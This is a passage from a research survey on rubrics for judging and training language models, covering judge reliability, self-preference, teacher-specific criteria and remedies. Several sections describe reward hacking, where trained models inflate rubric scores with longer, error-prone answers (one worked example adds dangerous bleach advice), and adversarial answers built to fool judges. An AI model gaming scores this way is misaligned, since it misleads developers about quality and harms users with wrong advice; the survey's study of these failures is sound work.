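Roy and colleagues also ran a test that makes it harder for the judge to bypass the criteria. DeepSeek-V3 scored both answers on each criterion, and a regression predicted the choice from the score differences alone. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Inverse Constitutional AI to 70% for CritiQ, a wider spread than in the main test. This is better evidence that the criteria carry information, but a judge may still give higher scores on every criterion to the answer it rates higher overall.

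### How much a rubric moves the verdict

Accuracy changes only when a rubric reverses a verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, use a more sensitive measure, the change in the probability that the judge assigns to the preferred answer:

shift = P(preferred answer, with rubric) − P(preferred answer, without rubric)

If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the shift is 0.15, even though the judge picks the same answer both times. A negative shift means the rubric pushed the judge towards the wrong answer.

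Kawabata and Sugawara tested two small judges on difficult pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The models that the judges were based on wrote the rubrics. Most shifts were close to zero, which could mean that the judges ignored the rubrics or that the rubrics contained little of use. To find out which, they had GPT-5 rate five rubrics for each pair, then selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one poor one.

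| Accuracy, % | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random rubric | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Highly rated rubric | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poorly rated rubric | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The rubrics clearly influenced the judges. Good ones helped by 8 to 14 points, and poor ones did nearly as much harm. A random rubric had little effect on average, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss both effects. However, GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a rubric could get a high rating partly because it pointed to the right answer. This exaggerates the benefit of rubric quality.

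Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to decide whether a rubric was helpful or misleading, and to ignore it if it seemed misleading. When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, this judge, based on Qwen3-8B, was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary judge. But the training labels count a rubric as helpful if it moves the judge towards the preferred answer for any reason, so "is longer" would usually count as helpful for the historian's original pairs.

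### Errors of the rubric and errors of the judge

If a rubric predicts an expert's judgments badly, the rubric may be wrong, or the judge model may be applying a good rubric badly. One way to tell is to change only the scoring procedure and keep the rubric and judge model the same. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with human-written rubrics and human scores in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*.

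Their method, RULERS, addresses three kinds of judge error. A judge may interpret the same criterion differently from one answer to the next, so RULERS turns the rubric into a detailed checklist once and reuses it unchanged. A judge may give scores that nothing in the text supports, so RULERS requires it to cite evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible. And a judge may be stricter or more lenient than people, so RULERS uses 200 human-scored examples to convert its results to the human scale.

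The table shows the weighted kappa between GPT-4o-mini's scores and the human scores. In the middle column, the judge gives one overall score, and the only addition is the conversion to the human scale.

| Task | Direct score | Direct score, converted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
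| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Agreement on the learners' essays more than doubles, even though the source rubric and judge model stay the same. A developer who saw only the 0.24 might have wrongly discarded the rubric. On summaries, the gain is small, and a simpler checklist method did better with both Llama judges.

RULERS doesn't separate the two kinds of error completely. Its checklist spells out details that the original rubric may leave open, and its conversion step learns from human scores how to combine the ratings for different qualities. Both are arguably changes to the rubric. The converted direct scores are also at a disadvantage, because the conversion step has only one number to work with. Hong, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that RULERS can't repair a vague or incomplete rubric.

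Qian and colleagues measured judge errors more directly. They started with answers that met every expert criterion and edited each one slightly so that it failed a single criterion. Two judges received the expert criteria and had to identify the failed one without marking any other as unmet. One judge succeeded on only 26.8% of the answers and the other on 33.9%. Telling the judges which broader quality each criterion belonged to raised these figures by three to four points.

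These results look worse than they are, because a single mistake on any criterion counts as a failure. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of criteria would get all ten criteria of a rubric right only 35% of the time. An edit may also make an answer fail more than the intended criterion. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, making an answer fail one expert criterion made it fail at least one other in the same rubric in 53% of cases, so some of the extra faults that Qian and colleagues' judges reported may have been real.

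### Changing one thing at a time

Stronger tests change the rubric or an answer and check whether the judgments change as expected. The simplest is to remove one criterion and run the held-out test again. If accuracy falls, the judge was using that criterion. If it doesn't, the criterion may be useless, the judge may apply it without being told to, or another criterion may cover the same cases. For example, in a rubric with both "cites a source" and "is longer", removing either one would change nothing on the historian's original pairs, so the developer would have to remove both to see an effect.

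Quinn and colleagues evaluate an induced rubric partly by removing one criterion at a time. But their labels record whether the agent completed the task, not what an expert thought of its work. Removing criteria also shows only which ones the judge relies on, and the expert may have had other reasons for their judgment.

A developer can learn about the expert's reasons by editing one property of an answer and asking the expert to choose again. For the historian, the developer could delete the citation and add a neutral sentence of the same length. If her choice changes, the citation mattered. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* by reversing which answer was longer, but they replaced whole answers instead of editing them, and they weren't testing an induced rubric.

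*Interventional Transfer* tested whether answers edited to fail a model-written rubric also do worse on an expert's rubric, which it used in place of the expert's own judgment. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, and three other models each wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answers as little as possible so that they failed every criterion in one of these rubrics. The edited answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before.

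Improvements carried over much less. Answers edited to meet every generated criterion gained at most 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. That gain came with rubrics from Claude Opus 5, and the gains for the other two models were not clearly different from zero. The usual comparisons of criteria and scores had given all three models middling results and had not shown this difference.

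The loss is easier to produce than the gain, because an answer that fails every sensible criterion is probably bad by any standard. Edits that target a single criterion are therefore more informative. Editing an answer to fail one generated criterion it had met didn't lower its score on the expert rubric in 47% to 57% of cases, and editing it to meet one it had missed didn't raise the score in 82% to 87%. The test still needs to be repeated with rubrics induced from expert judgments and with experts reading the edited answers, since it had neither.

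Synthetic answers can also help a developer choose between versions of a rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares versions using pairs of synthetic answers that reflect their criteria. The method averaged 79.2% accuracy on nine test sets, versus 74.3% when it compared only the wording of the rubrics. One check is whether a strong answer that violates an additional criterion would improve by meeting it.

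Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning tests whether the results depend on the phrasing. Roy and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each criterion and found that the average rank correlation between versions ranged from 0.37 for Auto-Rubric to 0.70 for AgentEval. Hong, Yao and colleagues also reversed the order of the criteria, and found that RULERS was less sensitive to such changes than methods that gave the judge the original rubric. A rubric that fails this test is unreliable, but passing it is weak evidence of validity, because a criterion such as "is longer" would give much the same verdicts however a developer worded it.

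The most direct test is to ask new experts to judge pairs on which the rubric and a plausible alternative predict opposite choices. Roy et al. and Quinn et al. both used new cases from the datasets they had learned from, so neither study did this. The test can be small, because every pair distinguishes the rubric from the alternative. With 20 such pairs, an expert who chose at random would have only about a 2% chance of siding with the rubric on 15 or more.

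## Detecting criteria that only describe the teacher

When a rubric comes from the answers of a stronger teacher model, its criteria may describe only how that model writes. For example, "Ends with a summary table" might separate the teacher's answers from everyone else's without separating good answers from bad ones. Such teacher-specific criteria are hard to spot by reading, because the teacher's answers are usually good and its habits can look like part of what makes them good.

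### How a teacher's habits become requirements

A rubric based on a single reference answer can require one way of doing a task, as the sodium bicarbonate rubric did with one author's calculation and dose. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this among the defects reviewers should look for. If a user asks for Python code to read a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), a sound rubric gives points for reading the file correctly and handling commas inside quotation marks. It requires a particular software library only if the user asked for it or no other would work as well.

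A teacher's mistakes can become criteria too. If the teacher dates a treaty to the wrong year, the rubric may require that year, and correct answers then fail. The risk is greatest when the teacher also writes the rubric, since a model that gave the wrong year in its answer is likely to repeat it in the rubric. Hong and colleagues warn that a student model may learn such errors as if they were logical rules. In their main experiments with ROPD, the teacher also wrote the rubrics and judged the student, so if it preferred numbered steps, that preference could affect its answers, the rubrics and the judgments, with no second source to correct it.

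Showing the judge the reference answer can also make the judge easier to mislead. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a reference answer to help them score pairs of answers, and DeepSeek-V3 became 4.7 percentage points more accurate. The researchers then edited the worse answer in each pair to exploit the reference while trying to preserve the answer's meaning. On these pairs, having the reference made DeepSeek-V3 1.7 points less accurate. Edits that moved an answer closer to the reference's approach misled another judge, QwQ-32B, more than 45% of the time. ROPD avoids this particular problem by not showing the judge the teacher's answers.

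### When the stronger model's answer isn't better

Filters based on the strong-weak edge, the gap between a stronger and a weaker model's pass rates, assume that the stronger model's answers are better. Tkachenko and colleagues accept that this may not hold for every answer, but consider exceptions unlikely if the developer chooses the two models well.

Exceptions are most likely when a good answer requires restraint. Besides caution and brevity, Shen and colleagues mention refusals and well-calibrated uncertainty. For example, a user might ask how well a herbal remedy works, and the large model might give a confident, detailed account while the small one replies that the evidence is thin. If this happens often, a criterion that rewards admitting uncertainty will favour the small model, and the filter will delete that criterion.

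Bad criteria can be accepted even when the stronger model's answers really are better, because those answers also reflect its habits. For example, a criterion requiring a summary table gets a high edge simply because the weaker model seldom makes one. Choosing two models that are further apart in ability makes it safer to assume that the stronger model's answers are better, but probably worsens this problem, because the models will also differ more in length, layout and tone.

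Filtering criteria against more models helps detect those that only describe the teacher. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, uses a ranking of 16 models instead of a single weak model. A criterion that describes one model's habit is unlikely to match the whole ranking, although one that describes a habit shared by the best models could still pass.

### Comparing the teacher with equally good answers

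A more direct test holds quality constant. The developer collects answers by experts and other models that are as good as the teacher's, and calculates for each criterion:

teacher gap = pass rate on the teacher's answers − pass rate on equally good answers by others

Suppose an owner writes that their dog has eaten a bar of dark chocolate. The teacher answers 20 times, and a model induces criteria from those answers. Vets and several other models then write their own answers. A panel of vets rates all the answers without seeing the rubric or the authors' names, and the developer keeps 20 that the panel considers as good as the teacher's. A weak model also answers 20 times.

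| Criterion | Teacher, % | Equally good answers, % | Weak model, % | Strong-weak edge | Teacher gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to phone a vet now | 95 | 90 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Asks for the dog's weight | 90 | 80 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Ends with a table of symptoms | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Says symptoms start within 30 minutes | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Selecting criteria by the strong-weak edge would keep all four, and the edge is highest for the table of symptoms. The teacher gap is large only for the table and the claim about 30 minutes. That claim is the teacher's error, since symptoms usually take hours to appear. With 20 answers in each group, the small gaps for the first two criteria could easily be chance, but the two large gaps could not.

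A large gap is a reason to examine a criterion but not to delete it automatically, because the other answers might be equally good overall and still lack something useful that the teacher always includes. A small gap can also mislead. If the other models learned from the teacher's outputs, they may also end their answers with tables, so the comparison needs some answers that people wrote.

The test takes more work for a prompt-specific rubric because it requires many good answers to one question. For a reusable rubric, one good answer to each of many questions is enough, as long as the teacher answered the same questions.

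### Improving a good answer that lacks the feature

A developer can test whether a flagged criterion matters by taking a good answer that fails it, editing the answer to meet it, and seeing whether the answer gets better. *Rubrics on Trial* automates this check for every criterion that a model proposes to add to a rubric.

The paper illustrates the danger with a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all weighted equally. A reply that correctly says "Canberra" but fails both style criteria scores one third, while a wrong reply that meets both scores two thirds.

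Deleting a feature from an answer is a poor test of whether the answer needs that feature. In another example from the paper, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." The model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits the answer as little as possible to violate the criterion. The edit removes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The original is obviously better, so the criterion seems valuable, but only because the edit removed the whole justification.

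The method therefore also has the model write an answer that breaks the criterion from the start but is otherwise as good as possible. One such answer is that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits this answer to meet the criterion by using two steps. The two versions turn out equally good when compared, so the criterion is unnecessary. The method adds a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons. Removing the comparison that starts from a good alternative lowered average accuracy on nine test sets from 79.2% to 76.1%.

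Reading the criteria was much less reliable than comparing answers written to fit them. In a separate experiment, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and two other models judged which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time from the rubrics' wording and 91% from the answers. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. Criteria that describe a teacher's harmless habits would probably be harder to catch than these deliberately harmful ones.

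In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the criteria, wrote the answers and compared them. If that model treats a table of symptoms as an improvement, it may propose a criterion asking for one and then prefer every answer that has it. The check would be more convincing if an expert made the comparisons. The paper points out that a model may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

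### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge usually produces the pass rates used to calculate the teacher gap. If the teacher is also the judge, it may miss failures in its own answers, making a good criterion look teacher-specific.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias with 12 models that each wrote answers and judged everyone's. They began with criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and others from 5,685 tests of computer code in LiveCodeBench. For criteria that an answer had failed, they counted how often each judge wrongly marked them as met, and calculated:

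self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on unrelated models' answers

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On the coding tests, eight were clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but this ratio reflects few errors because GPT-5 got only about 3% of its verdicts wrong there. The difficulty of detecting strong models' mistakes doesn't fully explain the bias. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest group.

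Asking judges to choose between two answers produced much more bias than having them check criteria. Asking them for an overall rating produced about the same amount.

No program can settle HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. They then calculated how many points, on a 100-point scale, each judge added to its own score compared with its usual leniency. These are the results for five judges:

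| Judge | Ratio on coding tests | Ratio on HealthBench | Points added to own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

The bias varies widely between models. On HealthBench, six of the 12 ratios were clearly above 1 and four were clearly below it. Gemma 3 4B added 5.8 and 8.5 points to the scores of two larger Gemma models. All five reference judges belonged to the model families under test, so the majority verdict may share some of the bias. Pombal and colleagues think this makes the effect look smaller than it is.

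Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault than for those that reward a strength, and stronger still for criteria on communication, global health and when to refer someone to emergency care. It was comparatively weak for criteria on following instructions, which are easier to verify.

Researchers disagree about what causes self-preference. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, found that models rated their own feedback higher, and teaching assistants' feedback lower, than human experts did. It attributes this to judges preferring text that their training makes predictable, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to how well a judge could recognise its own answers than to predictability.

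### Judges that favour their own students

In distillation, the judge scores a student's answers instead of its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour students that learned from them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Each student, a small model, then learned to imitate one large model's answers, and the three large models judged the students against each other.

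Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the 50% average of the two. The leakage score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its own student. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

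The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that had written the training answers:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score, % |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| That model had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 |

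Part of the drop in the last row may come from the older judges being weaker, since a judge that chose at random would have no leakage.

The judges apparently didn't need to recognise their students. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove traces of style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. These changes reduced the score much less for Llama and Gemini.

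The leakage score was 23.6% for these students, who learned by imitating complete answers, but 5.2% for students who learned from a model's choices between pairs of answers. Training on rubric scores also avoids direct imitation, so it might leak less, but Li, Sun and colleagues did not test this. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, which suggests it matters most for the open-ended work that rubrics are meant to score.

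### An exam study that found no self-preference

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no sign that judges favoured their own model family. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Both families scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, the Luna judges by the larger margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while the Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864.

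The source of the rubric may explain much of why Lin's results differ from those of Pombal and colleagues. Most of Lin's rubrics included an official answer from the examination board. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges agreed with each other as well as before. Removing the official answers too lowered a measure of agreement from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. A judge's own preferences apparently have little effect when it has an independent answer key. A rubric induced from a teacher has no independent key, because the teacher supplied the answers.

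The studies also measured different things. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, while Lin compared average marks on answers that were mostly good. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the marks, and one of them, acting as judge, wrongly awards 15% of the marks it missed and 10% of those the other model missed. The self-preference ratio is 1.5, but the average marks differ by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin's experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

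Lin used one model per family, so also couldn't separate favouritism from a general difference between the models. No human graded the answers, and the judges gave all six sets of essays nearly the same marks, even with rubrics of up to 26 levels. The study supports using an official answer where one exists, but provides little evidence that prose can be judged reliably against a teacher's rubric.

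### Whether students come to write like the teacher

If a rubric mostly rewarded a teacher's habits, a student trained on it should write more and more like the teacher. Hong and colleagues measured how much students' wording overlapped with the teacher's during training on mathematics. At first, the ROPD student's overlap rose even faster than that of a student trained directly on the teacher's word probabilities. Later, the ROPD student's overlap fell while its accuracy and rubric scores continued to rise.

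The early rise suggests the rubrics rewarded some of the teacher's conventions, or at least that adopting them came with better scores. The later fall shows that the student's further gains didn't depend on sounding more like the teacher. Hong and colleagues suggest the student first learned basic reasoning conventions and then optimized for correct answers.

But overlap in wording is weak evidence about methods. A student could use different words and still follow the teacher's preferred proof, include the same unnecessary steps or order an answer in the same way. This result is also more likely in mathematics, because a wrong answer remains wrong however closely it follows the teacher's style. Medical advice and essay writing have no comparable constraint on imitating the teacher. It would be more informative to track whether students increasingly meet the criteria with large teacher gaps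 while experts' ratings stay flat.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Using teachers from different model families should weaken the influence of any one model's habits. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, drafts its criteria with several models to keep one model's blind spots out of the rubric. Direct evidence that this works is limited. For RubricHub, Li, Zhao and colleagues got only a small gain from adding drafts from several models, and that gain doesn't show whether the rubrics contained fewer teacher-specific criteria. ROPD's much larger gain from using four teacher answers instead of one isn't evidence for using different teachers, since a single model wrote all four.

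Models from different companies may also share biases. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama could mean either that neither model favoured its own student or that both favoured the same features. In the second case, using one model to check the other would not reveal the shared bias.

Comparing varied answers can expose a bad rubric even if nobody knows which answer is best. In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet, with all other sheets left unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the calculated numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. The differences show that a rubric that looked complete doesn't specify whether pasted numbers are acceptable. A rubric induced from the first attempt alone might have required formulas without anyone noticing that this was a choice.

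Hiding who wrote an answer is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. With ROPD, it helped student models solve only about one more of the 30 AIME problems. In the leakage experiments, judges favoured their own students' answers without reliably recognising whose they were, so removing the names would leave much of that bias in place.

Researchers have tested separate judges more thoroughly. Less closely related judges showed less leakage, and a majority vote of five judges reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on IFEval. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judges mattered more than including many model families. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias. On human-labelled comparisons, Li, Sun and colleagues got the best result by measuring a judge's bias on separate examples and correcting for it. This reduced their measure of biased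 errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Telling the judge to be fair didn't help.

However, a separate judge can correct only the verdicts. If the rubric requires a table of symptoms, even a neutral judge will mark down every answer without one. Removing that criterion requires checking the rubric itself.

Expert review can provide this check if it asks whether a good answer would be worse without the feature a criterion describes. Experts can judge this more easily when they have a good answer that lacks the feature in front of them. Asking whether a criterion is valid is not enough. The experts in Akyürek and colleagues' study nearly always agreed on validity, but a criterion can be clear, accurate and relevant without being necessary. In *CLINB* (2025), a benchmark on climate science, scientists revised rubrics that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from expert-curated answers and rankings. Those drafts drew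 on more expert knowledge than rubrics based only on a teacher's answers, and the benefit of expert review for teacher-only rubrics remains largely untested.

Reviewers can keep a criterion that reflects only one of several good approaches by making it conditional. In *ReasModel* (2026), reviewers did this for mathematical modelling problems, so that a report isn't penalized for leaving out a method it didn't choose. Similarly, the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question could check the formula only in replies that use it.

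## What happens when a model is trained on an induced rubric

Omitting a criterion from a rubric does little harm to scoring if the answers rarely differ on that criterion. Training on the rubric can create such differences, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, and qualities the rubric doesn't list can get worse without lowering the score.

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Before training, the model replies in four sentences, all correct. After training, it writes twelve sentences. Three contain errors and another three repeat earlier points.

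| Criterion | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a mild acid such as vinegar | 3 | met | met |
| Says to rinse the kettle afterwards | 2 | met | met |
| Suggests what to do if some limescale remains | 2 | unmet | met |
| Explains what limescale is | 1 | unmet | met |
| Explains how to prevent it | 1 | unmet | met |
| Score | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

The score nearly doubles, but one of the errors is advice to add bleach to the vinegar if any limescale remains. This mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, yet the advice satisfies the third criterion. A criterion against dangerous advice would have seemed unnecessary before training, because hardly any reply would have mentioned bleach. The model only had to learn that extra suggestions raise the score, and each one adds to the risk of an error.

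### Judge errors and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rising score can mislead. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. Or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a judge that applies every criterion correctly gives the worse answer a higher score.

One study trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, whose rubrics come from reference responses and drafts by several models. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models, which had no part in the training, checked the results. The stronger judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts, and the weak one on 76% to 83%.

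Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one.

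Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, show that some verdicts depend little on the answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

### Better on the rubric, worse overall

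A more accurate judge can't make up for missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

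| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

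Other rubrics induced from good answers probably have the same imbalance. Reviewers' comments mostly list faults, so training on rubrics induced from them might instead lead a model to write short answers with little to criticise, but none of these experiments tested that.

The verdicts without a rubric are not neutral either, because the judges were told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the same models under two sets of judging instructions. One of their trained models beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and on 88.6% under the other set.

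The measured effect of rubric training can also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had two judge models, neither of which was shown the rubric, compare a model's answers from before and after rubric training. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. The comparison therefore gives much stronger evidence of a decline in medicine than in science.

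### How easily criteria can be exploited

A developer can look for weaknesses before training by trying to cheat the rubric. Roy and colleagues did this with rubrics from PReMISE and five other methods. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers intended to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored them from 0 to 10, and another model decided, without seeing the scores, whether each answer violated the purpose. The exploitation rate is the share of answers that scored at least 7 and that the second model marked as a violation.

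To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues give a model examples of answers that fooled the judge and answers the judge scored correctly. The model proposes a new wording, which might limit when the criterion applies, cap the score for answers with a certain fault, or replace an abstract quality with something observable. They accept the change only if it lowers the exploitation rate on separate data without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

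| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Exploitation rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.56 | 51.7 |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46.4 |
| PReMISE, repaired with a limit on lost agreement | 0.52 | 36.0 |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2 |
| PReMISE, repaired without that limit | 0.49 | 29.9 |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7 |

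The repair reduced the exploitation rate from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement, and accuracy on held-out choices stayed at about 65%. But high agreement doesn't make a rubric hard to exploit, because the same answer can mislead several judges into the same verdict. Judges agree about equally well on the criteria from AgentEval and Inverse Constitutional AI, yet the exploitation rates differ by almost 19 points.

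These rates are approximate. When the checking model confirmed an exploit, the majority of three human annotators agreed with it 72.7% of the time. A more skilled attacker might also find weaknesses that this one missed. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics, so it is unknown whether the repair would reduce reward hacking in practice.

### Five remedies tested in training

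Other researchers have trained models to test remedies. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts, while Fan and Yoon revise it as the student changes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides some of the criteria at each step. Ryu and colleagues penalise unnecessary or false content, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine into a score.

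| Remedy | Main result | Comparison | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair before training (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | Best in 13 of 15 comparisons | Other ways of generating rubrics | GPT-4.1's judgments on three general benchmarks |
| Revise during training (Fan and Yoon) | 72.0–78.4% correct | 51.6–72.4% with a fixed rubric | Known answers to medical research questions |
| Hide criteria (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | 57.4% on ResearchQA, 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard | 50.4% and 28.2% with all criteria | Benchmark rubrics, applied by a stronger judge |
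| Penalise bad content (Ryu and colleagues) | Preferred to the untrained model on 68.0% of prompts | 3.1% with the usual reward | GPT-5.4's preference without a rubric |
| Combine criteria differently (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | 36.8 | 26.0 with the usual sum, 54.1 without training | Physicians' criteria that weren't used in training |

The standards are too different for these results to rank the remedies, which also address different causes.

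### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, searches for loopholes in a rubric much as Rubricon does. One model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places the city in Asia would get full marks. A third model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

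Repair works better when the model writes out a bad answer than when it only describes possible defects. On nine sets of preference pairs, rubrics repaired with a written answer were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better answer, compared with 71.7% for those repaired with descriptions alone and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

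Repaired rubrics have a smaller advantage in training. On BiGGen-Bench, a general test of language models, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 when trained with repaired rubrics and 71.6 with rubrics from the best competing method. Even unrepaired rubrics improved all three models in the study on a measure that corrects for answer length, so training on an imperfect rubric doesn't always make answers worse. The most serious declines in the other studies were in medicine and science, where an additional claim may be more likely to be wrong than in general conversation.

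### Revising or hiding criteria during training

Repairs made before training can't cover every behaviour the student model will develop, so Fan and Yoon train in stages. Between stages, a model uses the student's latest answers to reword one ambiguous criterion, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They accept the new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and leaves the requirement unchanged. They also increase the weights of the kinds of criteria the student misses most often. During training, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content, and only the lowest of the three counts.

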